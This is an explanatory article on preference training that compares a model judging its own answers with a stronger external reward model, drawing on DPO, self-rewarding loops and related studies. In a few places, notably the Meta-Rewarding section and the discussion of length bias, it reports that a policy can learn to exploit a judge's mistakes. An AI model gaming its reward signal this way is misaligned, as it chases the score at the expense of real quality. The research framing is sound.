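# Self-judging versus a stronger external reward model in preference training

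## Where the reward in preference training comes from

In preference training, a language model learns from comparisons between answers. A developer first pretrains the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, then fine-tunes it on example answers to instructions (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). Preference training follows, in which the model's answers are compared with one another and the model is shifted towards the better ones. The comparisons can come from people, from a model trained on people's choices, or from a language model prompted to compare answers. A developer who prompts a language model can let the model in training score its own answers or use a different, more accurate model. Researchers disagree about which works better and why.

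### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

The policy is the model being trained, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, where $\theta$ denotes its weights. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a human labeller picks the better one. The resulting preference pair records which answer won ($y_w$) and which lost ($y_l$), but not how much better the winner was.

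To get from picks to numbers, the recipe assumes that each answer has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. This is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

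Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change these chances, so a score is meaningful only when compared with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

The reward model is whatever supplies the scores during training, and the classic kind is a model trained to score responses. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), a study of reward models that learn harmful preferences, describes how developers build one. They take an instruction-tuned language model and replace its final layer, which turns its internal state into next-token predictions, with a layer that outputs a single number. They then fit this network to preference pairs by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, which pushes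 the score of the preferred response $y_w$ above that of the rejected response $y_l$.

A prompted language model can do the same job without any such fitting. The model, called a judge, reads the prompt and the answers, then picks the better answer or gives each a score. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the field for statisticians, the judge's probability of preferring $y_1$ replaces the human probability, and any bias or overconfidence in the judge can distort what the policy learns.

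### From scores to a changed policy

With a reward model in hand, the developer looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved from those of the reference, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

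This objective has an exact solution, $\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, which shows how much a scoring error matters. If the reward model overrates an answer by one point, the answer's weight before normalisation grows by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 2.7 when $\beta = 1$ and about 7.4 when $\beta = 0.5$. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) works out the general case, with a "gold" reward that captures a user's preferences perfectly and a "proxy" reward that developers have in practice. It shows that the influence of the proxy's errors grows exponentially as the penalty weakens.

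No one can compute that solution directly for a real language model, because the normalisation runs over every possible answer. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) approximates it by sampling. The policy generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and PPO makes the answer's tokens more likely if the score is higher than expected and less likely if it is lower. The difference between the actual and expected scores is called the advantage, and PPO trains an extra network, the value model, to predict the expected score. PPO also limits each update by dropping a token from the gradient once its probability has moved past a set fraction in the favoured direction. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, count four models that PPO holds in memory at once: the policy, the reference, the reward model and the value model.

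Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without the value model. The policy samples a group of $G$ answers to one prompt, and each answer's advantage comes from its place in the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

GRPO makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. Wang and colleagues explain that PPO in RLHF subtracts the KL penalty from the reward before computing advantages, while GRPO adds the penalty as a separate term, so its advantages depend only on the raw scores.

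Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs neither a separate scorer nor a sampling loop. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the exact solution above so that it expresses the reward in terms of the policy, and put the result into the Bradley-Terry formula. The troublesome normalising term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts one answer's reward from the other's. What remains is a loss on preference pairs:

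$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big], \qquad s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The implicit reward $s_\theta(x,y)$ is a score that comes from the policy's own probabilities. A training step raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, and the change is larger when the implicit reward ranks the loser above the winner.

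DPO originally trained on a fixed set of pairs. Developers now often run it in rounds, in which the current policy writes new answers, something labels them, and DPO produces the next policy. These answers are called on-policy because they are sampled from the model being trained. DPO doesn't supply the new labels, so the developer has to choose a source for them.

### What "its own reward model" can mean

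Several different arrangements are called self-judging. In the most literal one, a live self-judge, the policy itself is the judge, so the judge changes as the policy trains. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) prompt a model to score its own answers out of five, train it with DPO on the resulting pairs, and use the newly trained model as the judge in the next round. They contrast this with the standard reward model, which is frozen and so cannot improve along with the policy.

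A developer can also freeze a copy of the policy before training and use it as the judge throughout. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), a comparison of AI and human feedback, reports that training improved the policy even when the labeller was the exact checkpoint from which the policy started. The judge and the policy are no longer the same model after the first update, and they differ more as training continues.

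Other methods score answers without prompting a model to judge them. For example, the implicit reward of a DPO-trained model can rank new answers. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical paper, defines its self-reward as the log-probability of an answer under the current policy. It classifies this as "LLM-as-a-Judge", a term that usually refers to prompted judging, but log-probabilities and prompted judgments can easily disagree. A model may give high probability to a common mistake and still mark it down when prompted to assess it carefully. A theorem about log-probabilities therefore does not automatically apply to a model that grades answers against written criteria.

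A reward model can also start from the policy's checkpoint. In standard RLHF, as Rafailov and colleagues note, developers often initialise the reward model from the SFT model and add a scoring layer. The reward model then shares the policy's pretraining and fine-tuning, so its representations resemble the policy's. It also learns from preference pairs labelled by people or other models, which give it information that the policy lacks.

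There are two main kinds of external reward model. One is a trained scorer that comes from a different chain of pretrained and fine-tuned checkpoints than the policy. The other is a prompted judge, typically a larger commercial model, that ranks answers better than the policy can.

| Reward model | Relation to the policy | During training | Where its preferences come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live self-judge | The same model | Changes with the policy | The policy's own knowledge and any seed examples of judging |
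| Frozen copy | The policy's starting checkpoint | Fixed | The starting policy's knowledge |
| Implicit reward or log-probability | Computed from the policy's answer probabilities | Fixed or updated each round | Whatever data shaped those probabilities |
| Scorer started from the policy's checkpoint | Same lineage, different weights | Usually fixed | Preference pairs from people or other models |
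| Scorer of another lineage | Different model | Usually fixed | A different pretraining and its own preference pairs |
| Prompted stronger judge | Different model | Fixed | The judge's own training |

An independently trained reward model can be more or less closely related to the policy it scores. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as its independently trained scorer, which shares a lineage with policies built on Meta's Llama 3.1 but not with those from the Qwen family.

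### Whose judge, and how good a judge

Most discussions of these arrangements conflate whether the judge is the same model as the policy with how accurate the judge is. A developer who replaces a small self-judge with a leading commercial model changes both at once, so if the policy then improves faster, the developer can't tell from that result which change was responsible. Calling the new judge "stronger" obscures this problem, because the word can mean larger, more capable in general or better at judging.

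Here "stronger" has one meaning. For a policy $\pi$, the accuracy of a judge $J$ is

$$\mathrm{Acc}_\pi(J) = \Pr_{x,\; y_1, y_2 \sim \pi}\big[\,J \text{ ranks } y_1, y_2 \text{ as a trusted standard does}\,\big]$$

and one judge is stronger than another, for that policy, if its accuracy is higher. The trusted standard might be an answer key or a panel of experts. In laboratory studies it is often a large "gold" reward model that stands in for people, a set-up that *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces to work by Gao and colleagues in 2023. Because the definition refers to the policy's own answers, a judge can be the stronger of two at the start of training and the weaker later, once the policy has begun to write answers of a different kind.

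A model's size is a poor guide to how accurately it judges answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 reward models on picking the one correct answer out of four. Skywork's reward model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 84.1, while a 70-billion-parameter reward model that the team trained from Llama averaged 76.1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted to act as a judge, averaged 79.5. The ranking also varied by subject, and in mathematics Gemini scored 89.8 and Skywork 77.6.

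Even a good benchmark measures something slightly different from what the definition above describes. The answers in RewardBench 2 came from 20 different models and some human writers, so a high average score does not guarantee accuracy on any one policy's answers. The measure used by Yuan and colleagues has the same limitation. They tracked their model's skill as a judge by its agreement with human rankings of answers that people had written, which shows whether the model was becoming a better judge in general but not how well it ranked the answers it was about to train on.

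A reward model can be good at picking among a policy's answers but poor for training that policy if it was built from a different checkpoint. Malik and colleagues ran PPO on one policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with 17 different reward models. Some of the top scorers on the benchmark improved the policy little when they had started from a different checkpoint, even one that shared its Llama 3.1 base. However, benchmark scores predicted well how much the reward models helped when they only had to choose the best of 16 answers from the same policy.

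### One pair, two labels

In an invented example, a policy samples two answers to this question: "A coat costs 80 euros. The shop cuts the price by 25% and later raises the new price by 25%. What does the coat cost now?" Answer A is clearly written but wrong. It says that the cut and the rise cancel out, and gives 80 euros. Answer B correctly goes from 80 to 60 and then to 75 euros. Suppose the self-judge makes the same error as answer A and gives A 4 out of 5 and B 2, while an external judge gives A 1 and B 5.

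Under DPO with $\beta = 0.1$, at the first step, the policy still equals the reference, so both implicit rewards are zero and the pair gets a weight of $0.1 \times \sigma(0) = 0.05$. The self-judge's label makes A the winner, and the weights move along

$$0.05\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(A \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(B \mid x)\big]$$

which makes the wrong answer more likely and the right one less likely. The external judge's label reverses the signs. The two steps are equal in size and opposite in direction.

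GRPO gives the same result. In a group of these two answers, the self-judge's marks have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, so A gets an advantage of +1 and B gets −1. The external judge's marks have the same mean but a standard deviation of 2, so A gets −1 and B gets +1. The external judge's marks are further apart, but with only two answers in the group, normalisation removes that difference, and only the order of the marks affects the advantages.

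Suppose several rounds of self-labelling have doubled A's probability relative to the reference and halved B's. A's implicit reward then exceeds B's by $0.1 \times \ln 4 \approx 0.14$. A further label for A would enter the DPO gradient with a factor of $\sigma(-0.14) \approx 0.47$, and a label for B with a factor of about 0.53. DPO therefore pushes harder when a label contradicts the current order, but only slightly at this stage, and it pushes towards the right order only if the pair receives a correct label.

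Neither update depends on which model produced the label. If both judges had ranked A first, the DPO step would have been the same. When the answers are fixed and the judge is frozen, the choice of judge can therefore affect training only through the labels or scores it gives. With a live self-judge, the choice also matters because every update to the policy changes the judge.

Both positions in the dispute start from this mechanism. On the matching view, a reward model trains the policy better when it is the policy or stays close to it, because the two have matching representations and knowledge. This view lies behind the proposal in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) to feed the policy's internal states into the reward model. On the accuracy view, a stronger external judge trains the policy better because its labels are more often right and harder to exploit. This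 view fits the warning in *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a survey of prompted judges, that accurate rewards are hard to ensure when one model is both policy and judge.

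## How a model labels its own answers

The most direct way to match the reward model to the policy is to let the policy label its own answers. Yuan and colleagues published the standard procedure in January 2024, using Meta's open model Llama 2 70B. Later methods mostly keep this training loop but change the labeling method.

### The self-rewarding loop

The loop needs some human data to start. Yuan and colleagues took 3,200 instructions with highly ranked human answers from Open Assistant, a public collection of human-written conversations. They added 1,630 examples of judging, each with a question, an answer, a short justification and a score out of five. A model fine-tuned on the first set wrote the justifications and scores. Yuan and colleagues kept only the evaluations whose scores put the answers in the same order as the human rankings, so the model's first standard for a good answer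 comes partly from people.

Fine-tuning Llama 2 70B on both sets gives the first model, M1. A round of self-training then has five steps:

1. A language model writes new prompts after seeing eight examples. In the main experiments this was a fixed outside model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, and not the policy.
2. The policy samples four answers to each prompt.
3. The same policy, now prompted as a judge, scores each answer three times, and the average becomes the reward.
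4. The answer with the highest average becomes the winner and the one with the lowest becomes the loser. If the two scores are equal, the pair drops out.
5. DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ trains the policy on these pairs. The result, M2, answers and judges in the next round.

The judging prompt scores an answer by adding up points. The first is for being relevant, the second for covering a substantial part of the question, and the third for answering its basic elements usefully. The fourth is for a clear, direct and well-organised answer in an assistant's voice, and the fifth is for an expert answer tailored to the question with nothing superfluous. No point depends explicitly on the answer being correct, so the well-written but wrong answer about the price of the coat could earn most of them. The prompt's wording also matters. Before any training on judging examples, the model agreed with human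 rankings on 65.1% of pairs with this prompt, but on only 26.6% with an older prompt that described the five scores as alternative quality levels.

Two further experiments show that the judging examples and the losing answers both mattered. When Yuan and colleagues left out the judging examples, the scores clustered at four, so few usable pairs remained (541 in the first round of DPO, against 3,964 in the main experiment), and the resulting models were much weaker. They also tried plain fine-tuning on 11,254 answers that the model had given full marks, without any losing answers. That model did no better than the baseline, winning 29% of comparisons and losing 30%.

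### Three rounds of Llama 2 70B

The main benchmark was AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's. The second benchmark was MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 scores answers out of ten.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | MT-Bench | Judging: pairs ranked as people did | Mean answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 (seed data only) | 9.9% | 6.78 | 78.7% | 1,092 |
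| M2 | 15.4% | 7.01 | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| M3 | 20.4% | 7.25 | 81.7% | 2,552 |

GPT-4 judged M2's answer better than M1's on 55.5% of 256 other prompts and worse on 11.7%, with the rest tied. M3 beat M2 by 47.7% to 12.5%. When the researchers themselves compared answers to 50 prompts blind, their judgments also favored the later models.

The judge improved even though the later rounds contained no new judging examples. Yuan and colleagues suggest a model that follows instructions better also follows judging instructions better. But most of the improvement came earlier, when training on seed examples filtered using human rankings raised the judge's agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%. Two rounds of self-training then added three points.

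Llama 2's answers more than doubled in length over the same rounds, and the win rates in the table are not adjusted for length. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of loop on Mistral 7B Instruct for three rounds. Its raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 16.1% to 28.4%, while the length of its answers grew from 1,549 to 2,871. The length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the judge's bias toward long answers, rose only from 23.5% to 24.0%. Longer answers may also explain some of Llama 2's gain.

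The gains were also uneven. The score on MT-Bench's mathematics, coding and reasoning questions rose from 3.83 to 4.17, while the score on the other categories rose from 8.55 to 9.10. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7% between M1 and M3. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has.

Yuan and colleagues did no training runs with an external judge on the same prompts. M3 beat Claude 2 and Gemini Pro on the leaderboard, but those models differ from it in nearly every respect, so the result is little evidence about the effect of the labels' source. The loop also used some outside judgment. Every 200 training steps, Claude 2 compared the latest answers with those of the previous checkpoint on 253 validation prompts, and the researchers used the results to decide when to stop. Claude 2 never labelled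 a training pair, but this check gave some protection against training too long on flawed labels.

### Choosing between two answers

Scores out of five are coarse, so good answers often tie. *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) introduces SELF-JUDGE, in which the model instead reads a question with two answers and picks the better one with a single token, A or B. Since models often favour an answer for its position, SELF-JUDGE runs each comparison twice, with the order swapped, and averages the probabilities. If the model gives an answer a 70% chance of being better when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, the average is 55% and that answer narrowly wins.

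A single round of fine-tuning on human preferences teaches the model both to answer and to choose between answers. Lee and colleagues then make two copies of the model. They train one as the policy and freeze the other, which serves as both the DPO reference and the judge. The judge's one-token verdict takes little enough compute to label new pairs throughout training. Yuan and colleagues, whose judge writes out its reasoning, instead label answers in large batches between updates.

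With Llama 2 7B and Anthropic's helpfulness data, SELF-JUDGE won 44.9% of comparisons against an older OpenAI model on the original AlpacaEval, while standard RLHF with a separate reward model won 33.5%. SELF-JUDGE's judge was only slightly more accurate than that reward model on held-out human preferences, at about 68% versus 66%.

The two runs also used different training algorithms, PPO for RLHF and DPO for SELF-JUDGE. When Lee and colleagues ran PPO with both kinds of reward, the order reversed. The separate reward model still gave 33.5%, while the judges gave between 26.2% and 29.6%. They attribute this to the probability of a choice token being a poor score for a single answer, even when the choice itself is sound. Self-judging alone therefore can't account for SELF-JUDGE's lead, which depended on using the judge's choices as preference pairs.

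### The implicit reward as a label

A DPO-trained model can label answers without a judging prompt, through the implicit reward $s_\theta$ from the previous section: $\beta$ times the difference between an answer's log-probabilities under the policy and under the reference. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$. Answer A has a log-probability of −40 under the policy and −44 under the reference, and answer B has −38 and −39. Their implicit rewards are

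$$s_\theta(A) = 0.1 \times (-40 + 44) = 0.4, \qquad s_\theta(B) = 0.1 \times (-38 + 39) = 0.1$$

A gets the higher implicit reward, although the policy is about seven times as likely to write B ($e^2 \approx 7.4$). Earlier preference training multiplied A's probability by about 55 and B's by less than three. So the implicit reward measures what that training favoured, which may differ from what the policy now writes most often.

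*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses implicit rewards in a training loop called DICE. The policy samples 16 answers to a prompt, and those with the highest and lowest implicit rewards become the winner and loser. DPO then runs again with the current policy as the new reference. The next round's implicit reward comes from comparing the newest policy with the one before it.

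Unadjusted, the implicit reward strongly favoured long answers, and its winners were on average 1,031 characters longer than its losers. Chen and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty $\alpha |y|$, where $|y|$ is the answer's length in characters. They choose $\alpha$ so that winners and losers have nearly equal lengths on average. With an illustrative $\alpha$ of 0.001, answer A above would lose to B if A were 400 characters longer than B, because its extra penalty of 0.4 would exceed its lead of 0.3. They also mix in preference pairs from the first round of DPO. In tests with one of the two models, an equal mix of old and new pairs worked best.

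After two rounds, DICE, which labels answers using the model's implicit reward, raised the length-controlled win rate of a model built on Llama 3 8B from 18.2% to 27.6%. Labels from the same model, prompted to score answers out of five, raised it to 21.8%. For Zephyr 7B, a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B, the implicit reward gave 20.7% after two rounds, while prompted scores gave 15.4% after one round and 14.1% after two. Chen and colleagues saw no continued improvement beyond three rounds.

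The DICE paper also compared how often the implicit reward and separate scorers agreed with GPT-4o on 500 pairs of answers from Zephyr. The implicit reward matched GPT-4o's choice on 69.8% of pairs. A scorer trained from the same checkpoint on the same preferences matched it on 62.4%, and an external scorer trained on 555,000 preferences matched it on 65.6%. This is some of the most direct evidence that a model's own reward signal can be well suited to judging its own answers. However, the test may have favoured the implicit reward because the pairs came from DICE's own preference dataset. That dataset pairs the answers that the length-adjusted implicit reward ranks highest and lowest, so the reward probably distinguished between them unusually clearly.

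### The probability of "Yes"

Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *IPO*, ask the model whether an answer is right and read the probabilities of its reply. Their method, Implicit Preference Optimization, uses a different question for chat, code, mathematics and safety, and the reward is

$$r(x,y) = \frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{Yes}) + p(\text{No})}$$

In one example, a correct function for computing Fibonacci numbers gets 0.67 and a faulty one gets 0.35. A model can rank the two functions this way even if it would have given both four out of five.

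Judging answers by the probability of "Yes" worked far better than five-point scoring on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with a known better answer. Mistral 7B Instruct ranked 78.1% of pairs correctly using the probability of "Yes" and 17.4% using five-point scores. Qwen 2.5 7B ranked 77.7% and 49.8% correctly. Five-point scores can fall well below the 50% expected from random guessing because they often tie, and a tie doesn't identify the better answer. In Yuan and colleagues' loop, a tie means one fewer training pair but doesn't create a wrong label, so these figures exaggerate the difference in label quality.

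Garg and colleagues then trained two models with DPO on 4,000 prompts, labeling the answers with the model's "Yes" probability, its five-point scores or Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model. For Mistral 7B, the average over five benchmarks was 54.4 with "Yes" probabilities, 53.1 with Skywork's labels and 48.0 with five-point scores. For Llama 3.2 1B, the averages were 13.2, 14.9 and 5.9. The larger model did about as well with its "Yes" labels as with Skywork's, and the smaller model did slightly worse. Each result comes from one run and 500 questions per benchmark, so differences of one or two points could easily be noise.

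### Two signals that disagree

A model trained this way produces at least two preference signals for any pair of answers: its verdict as a prompted judge and its implicit reward. Zhou and colleagues measured how often these signals disagreed after each of three rounds of prompted self-judging with Mistral 7B. The signals disagreed on 49.5%, 50.3% and 52.5% of newly written pairs, and on 50.0%, 48.6% and 48.3% of pairs from the previous round, which the model had already trained on.

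The two signals disagreed on half the pairs, as they would if either were random, and the judge nearly was. It was right on only about half of the RewardBench pairs where it expressed a preference. This complicates the matching view, because two rewards can come from the same weights and still be no more alike than unrelated judges. "The model's own reward" therefore doesn't refer to a single thing.

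As a remedy, Zhou and colleagues propose Self-Consistent Internal Rewards (SCIR), which trains the judge and the implicit reward to agree. At each step, both give a probability that the first answer in a pair is better. When one of them is confident, an extra loss term moves the other towards it, and DPO trains only on pairs for which both favour the same answer. Suppose the judge gives the first answer 90% and the implicit reward gives it 60%. DPO uses the pair, and the extra loss moves the implicit reward towards 90%. If the implicit reward had given 40%, DPO would skip the pair, but the extra loss would still move it towards 90%. Since the implicit reward is computed from the model's answer probabilities, changing it also changes the policy.

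The comparison on Mistral 7B included an external scorer from Skywork. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Source of labels | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted self-judge | 10.7% | 12.6% | 11.4% | 10.7% |
| Implicit reward | 10.7% | 10.4% | 12.5% | 14.2% |
| Skywork reward model | 10.2% | 12.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% |
| SCIR | 10.8% | 14.5% | 18.5% | 24.9% |

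Among the three simple sources, the external scorer did best, though only a little better than the implicit reward. SCIR's larger lead is harder to interpret because SCIR also averages four versions of the judging prompt, penalises length and relabels pairs as training proceeds, and the Skywork run did none of these. Zhou and colleagues reran SCIR's third round with one component missing at a time. The win rate was 22.7% without the loss that enforces agreement and 22.4% without the selection of agreed pairs. Both components help, but neither explains most of the gain in that round.

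On RewardBench, the pairs on which both signals agreed had more accurate labels than either signal gave alone. But both signals can make the same mistake, and a loss that rewards agreement cannot detect this.

### Training the judge

The original loop trains the policy on answers, and any improvement in its judging is a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) argues that this is why self-rewarding levels off: if the answers improve and the judge doesn't, the judge eventually can't tell the answers apart, or the policy learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. Its method therefore adds training pairs made of judgments.

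The experiment starts from Llama 3 8B Instruct, fine-tuned on the judging examples of Yuan and colleagues. For each prompt, the model writes seven answers and judges each one 11 times. The average scores determine which two answers form a preference pair, with shorter answers favoured when scores are close. The same model, prompted as a "meta-judge", then compares the 11 judgments of the answer whose scores vary most, two at a time and in both orders. A rating system like the one used in chess ranks the judgments, and the best and worst become a second preference pair. DPO training uses both kinds of pair in the first two rounds and only answer pairs in the last two.

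After four rounds, the length-controlled win rate rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. The ordinary self-rewarding loop, which used the same length rule, reached 35.5%. Most of that difference appeared in the last round, as the two methods were at 35.5% and 34.9%, respectively, after three rounds.

The evidence that the judge improved is less clear. In one test, the model picked the best and worst of seven of its own answers, and GPT-4 compared the two. GPT-4 agreed with the judge 61.7% of the time before the loop began. With judge training, agreement went to 60.1%, 61.6%, 63.4% and 64.5% over the four rounds. Without it, agreement fell to 55.2% and 54.9%, then recovered to 61.1% and 64.4%. Judge training seems mainly to have prevented an early decline. That may still have mattered, because each round's judge supplies the labels for the next.

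The meta-judge developed biases of its own. After one round of training, its preference for whichever judgment gave the higher score rose from 63.0% to 97.7%. The judge's average score rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of five, which left less room to separate good answers from better ones. The meta-judge's assessments may also be inaccurate, and nothing outside the model corrects them.

For a single round of the same experiment, Starling-RM-34B, an external reward model with 34 billion parameters, replaced the self-judge in choosing between answers. The win rate was 24.6%, compared with 27.9% for Meta-Rewarding, and a preference for long answers may explain the difference. The experiment didn't measure whether Starling ranked Llama's answers more accurately than Llama did, so the result doesn't show that a stronger judge would do worse.

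### When a self-label carries information

A model can learn from its own labels only if it judges answers better than it writes them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, make this precise. Let $J(f)$ be the average quality of the answers from a model $f$, and let a judge $g$ reweight those answers, for example by discarding the ones it scores poorly. The generation-verification gap is the resulting improvement:

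$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

Here $\hat u_g$ is the judge's score, $w$ turns scores into weights, and $f[w(\hat u_g)]$ is the reweighted distribution of answers. In self-judging, $f$ and $g$ are the same model.

For answers that are simply right or wrong, the gap takes a simple form. Suppose a share $p$ of answers is right, and the judge accepts right answers with probability $a$ and wrong ones with probability $b$. After filtering, the share of right answers is

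$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

Suppose 40% of the model's sampled answers are correct ($p = 0.4$), and the judge accepts 80% of the correct answers ($a = 0.8$) and 40% of the wrong ones ($b = 0.4$). Then 57% of the accepted answers are correct. If the judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often, this share stays at 40%, however many samples the model draws. If the two acceptance rates are reversed because the judge shares the policy's misconceptions, the share falls to 25%.

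Song and colleagues identify two other requirements. The answers must vary in quality, since filtering can't help if they are all equally good, and the updated model must closely match the filtered distribution. If the update loses at most $\varepsilon$ in quality, the new model improves by at least the gap minus $\varepsilon$. They recommend measuring the gap directly because a trained model can score higher for unrelated reasons, such as learning the answer format a benchmark expects.

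They sampled 128 answers per question from several families of pretrained models on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of mathematics problems. The smallest models and Llama 2 7B had a gap of zero or less with nearly every judging method, even though they solved some of the problems. For larger models, the gap as a share of the possible improvement grew with pretraining compute, provided the judge reasoned before giving a score. When one model judged another's answers, the gap grew with the judge's capability and shrank with the answering model's. That pattern fits the accuracy view, although the gap measures the effect of filtering answers, not the result of training on them.

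Under repeated self-training, the gap fell to about zero within a few rounds, at a rate that didn't depend on the model's size, and the answers became less diverse. Chen and colleagues saw no improvement beyond three rounds, which looks like the same effect. A model can exhaust the improvement available from its own judgment, after which further rounds of the same labelling help little.

A model can sometimes recognise a correct fact that it can't produce. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. Every model learned to recognise the correct answer before it could produce it, and further training on unrelated facts damaged recall much more than recognition. Similarly, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash could often recognise, but not recall, real stock prices and basketball scores from thinly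 documented years.

Recognising the right answer helps a self-judge only if the policy sometimes writes it. When a model almost never produces a fact it can recognise, its samples contain almost nothing correct to reward, and an external judge that only ranks those samples would have the same problem. Davidson and colleagues also found that when they changed a fact and retrained the models, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct too. A judge that accepts both can't reliably prefer the new one. The researchers supplied the candidate answers in these tests, so the results don't measure how well a model rejects its own mistakes.

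### A guarantee about confidence

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* offers a mathematical account of why repeated self-rewarding is stable. In its analysis, the reward is the log-probability of an answer under the current policy. In the example with answers A and B, this reward is higher for B, the more likely answer, while the implicit reward is higher for A.

The effect of such a reward follows from the exact solution in the previous section. With the current policy as the reference, the next policy is

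$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)\, e^{\log \pi_t(y \mid x)/\beta} \;=\; \pi_t(y \mid x)^{1 + 1/\beta}$$

Each round shifts probability toward the answers that were already more likely, without changing their order. With $\beta = 1$, three possible answers that start at 50%, 30% and 20% move to 66%, 24% and 11% after one round, and to 87%, 11% and 2% after two. Accuracy improves if the most likely answer is right and falls if it is wrong.

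The theorem covers the realistic case in which the model learns from a finite sample. It assumes that the class of models being trained contains the exact solution. It also assumes that the likeliest answer to every prompt always has a probability of at least $c > 0$, and that its log-probability always exceeds the runner-up's by at least $\gamma > 0$. Write $y_t^*(x)$ for the likeliest answer in round $t$. The initial model's lack of confidence is $\kappa_0$, the average of $1/\pi_0(y_0^*(x) \mid x)$ over prompts. With $n$ samples per round and a suitably small $\beta$, after $T$ rounds,

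$$\Pr_x\big[\pi_T(y_T^*(x) \mid x) \le 1-\delta\big] \;\lesssim\; \frac{S + I_T}{\gamma\delta\sqrt n}, \qquad S = c^{-1/2}, \qquad I_T = \kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

where $\lesssim$ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The left side is the share of prompts on which the final model still gives its favourite answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. More samples reduce that share, and $I_T$, the part that depends on the initial model, shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* takes this as the reason that repetition succeeds where a single update from a poor starting model can fail. A companion result shows that, in the worst case, one update leaves the model unsure of its favourite answer on a share of prompts of order at least $\sqrt{\kappa_0/n}$, again up to logarithmic factors.

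The assumptions limit how much the bound can explain. The minimum confidence $c$ applies in every round, including the one before training starts, so $\kappa_0$ can't exceed $1/c$. $I_T$ is therefore never larger than $S$, and extra rounds can at most halve the bound. The bound also depends on the probability of a whole answer, which is usually tiny. If the model gives each token in a 100-token answer a probability of 90%, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.00003. At that probability, the bound is informative only with at least tens of thousands of samples per round, while Yuan and colleagues trained on a few thousand pairs.

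More importantly for the choice of judge, $y_T^*$ is the model's own most likely answer, and no term in the theorem refers to the correct one. The theorem guarantees that the model becomes confident in its most likely answer, which improves accuracy only when that answer is already right. If a model's most likely answer to the question about the coat is 80 euros, the exact update pushes the probability of that answer towards one.

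## Does sharing a model match the reward to the policy?

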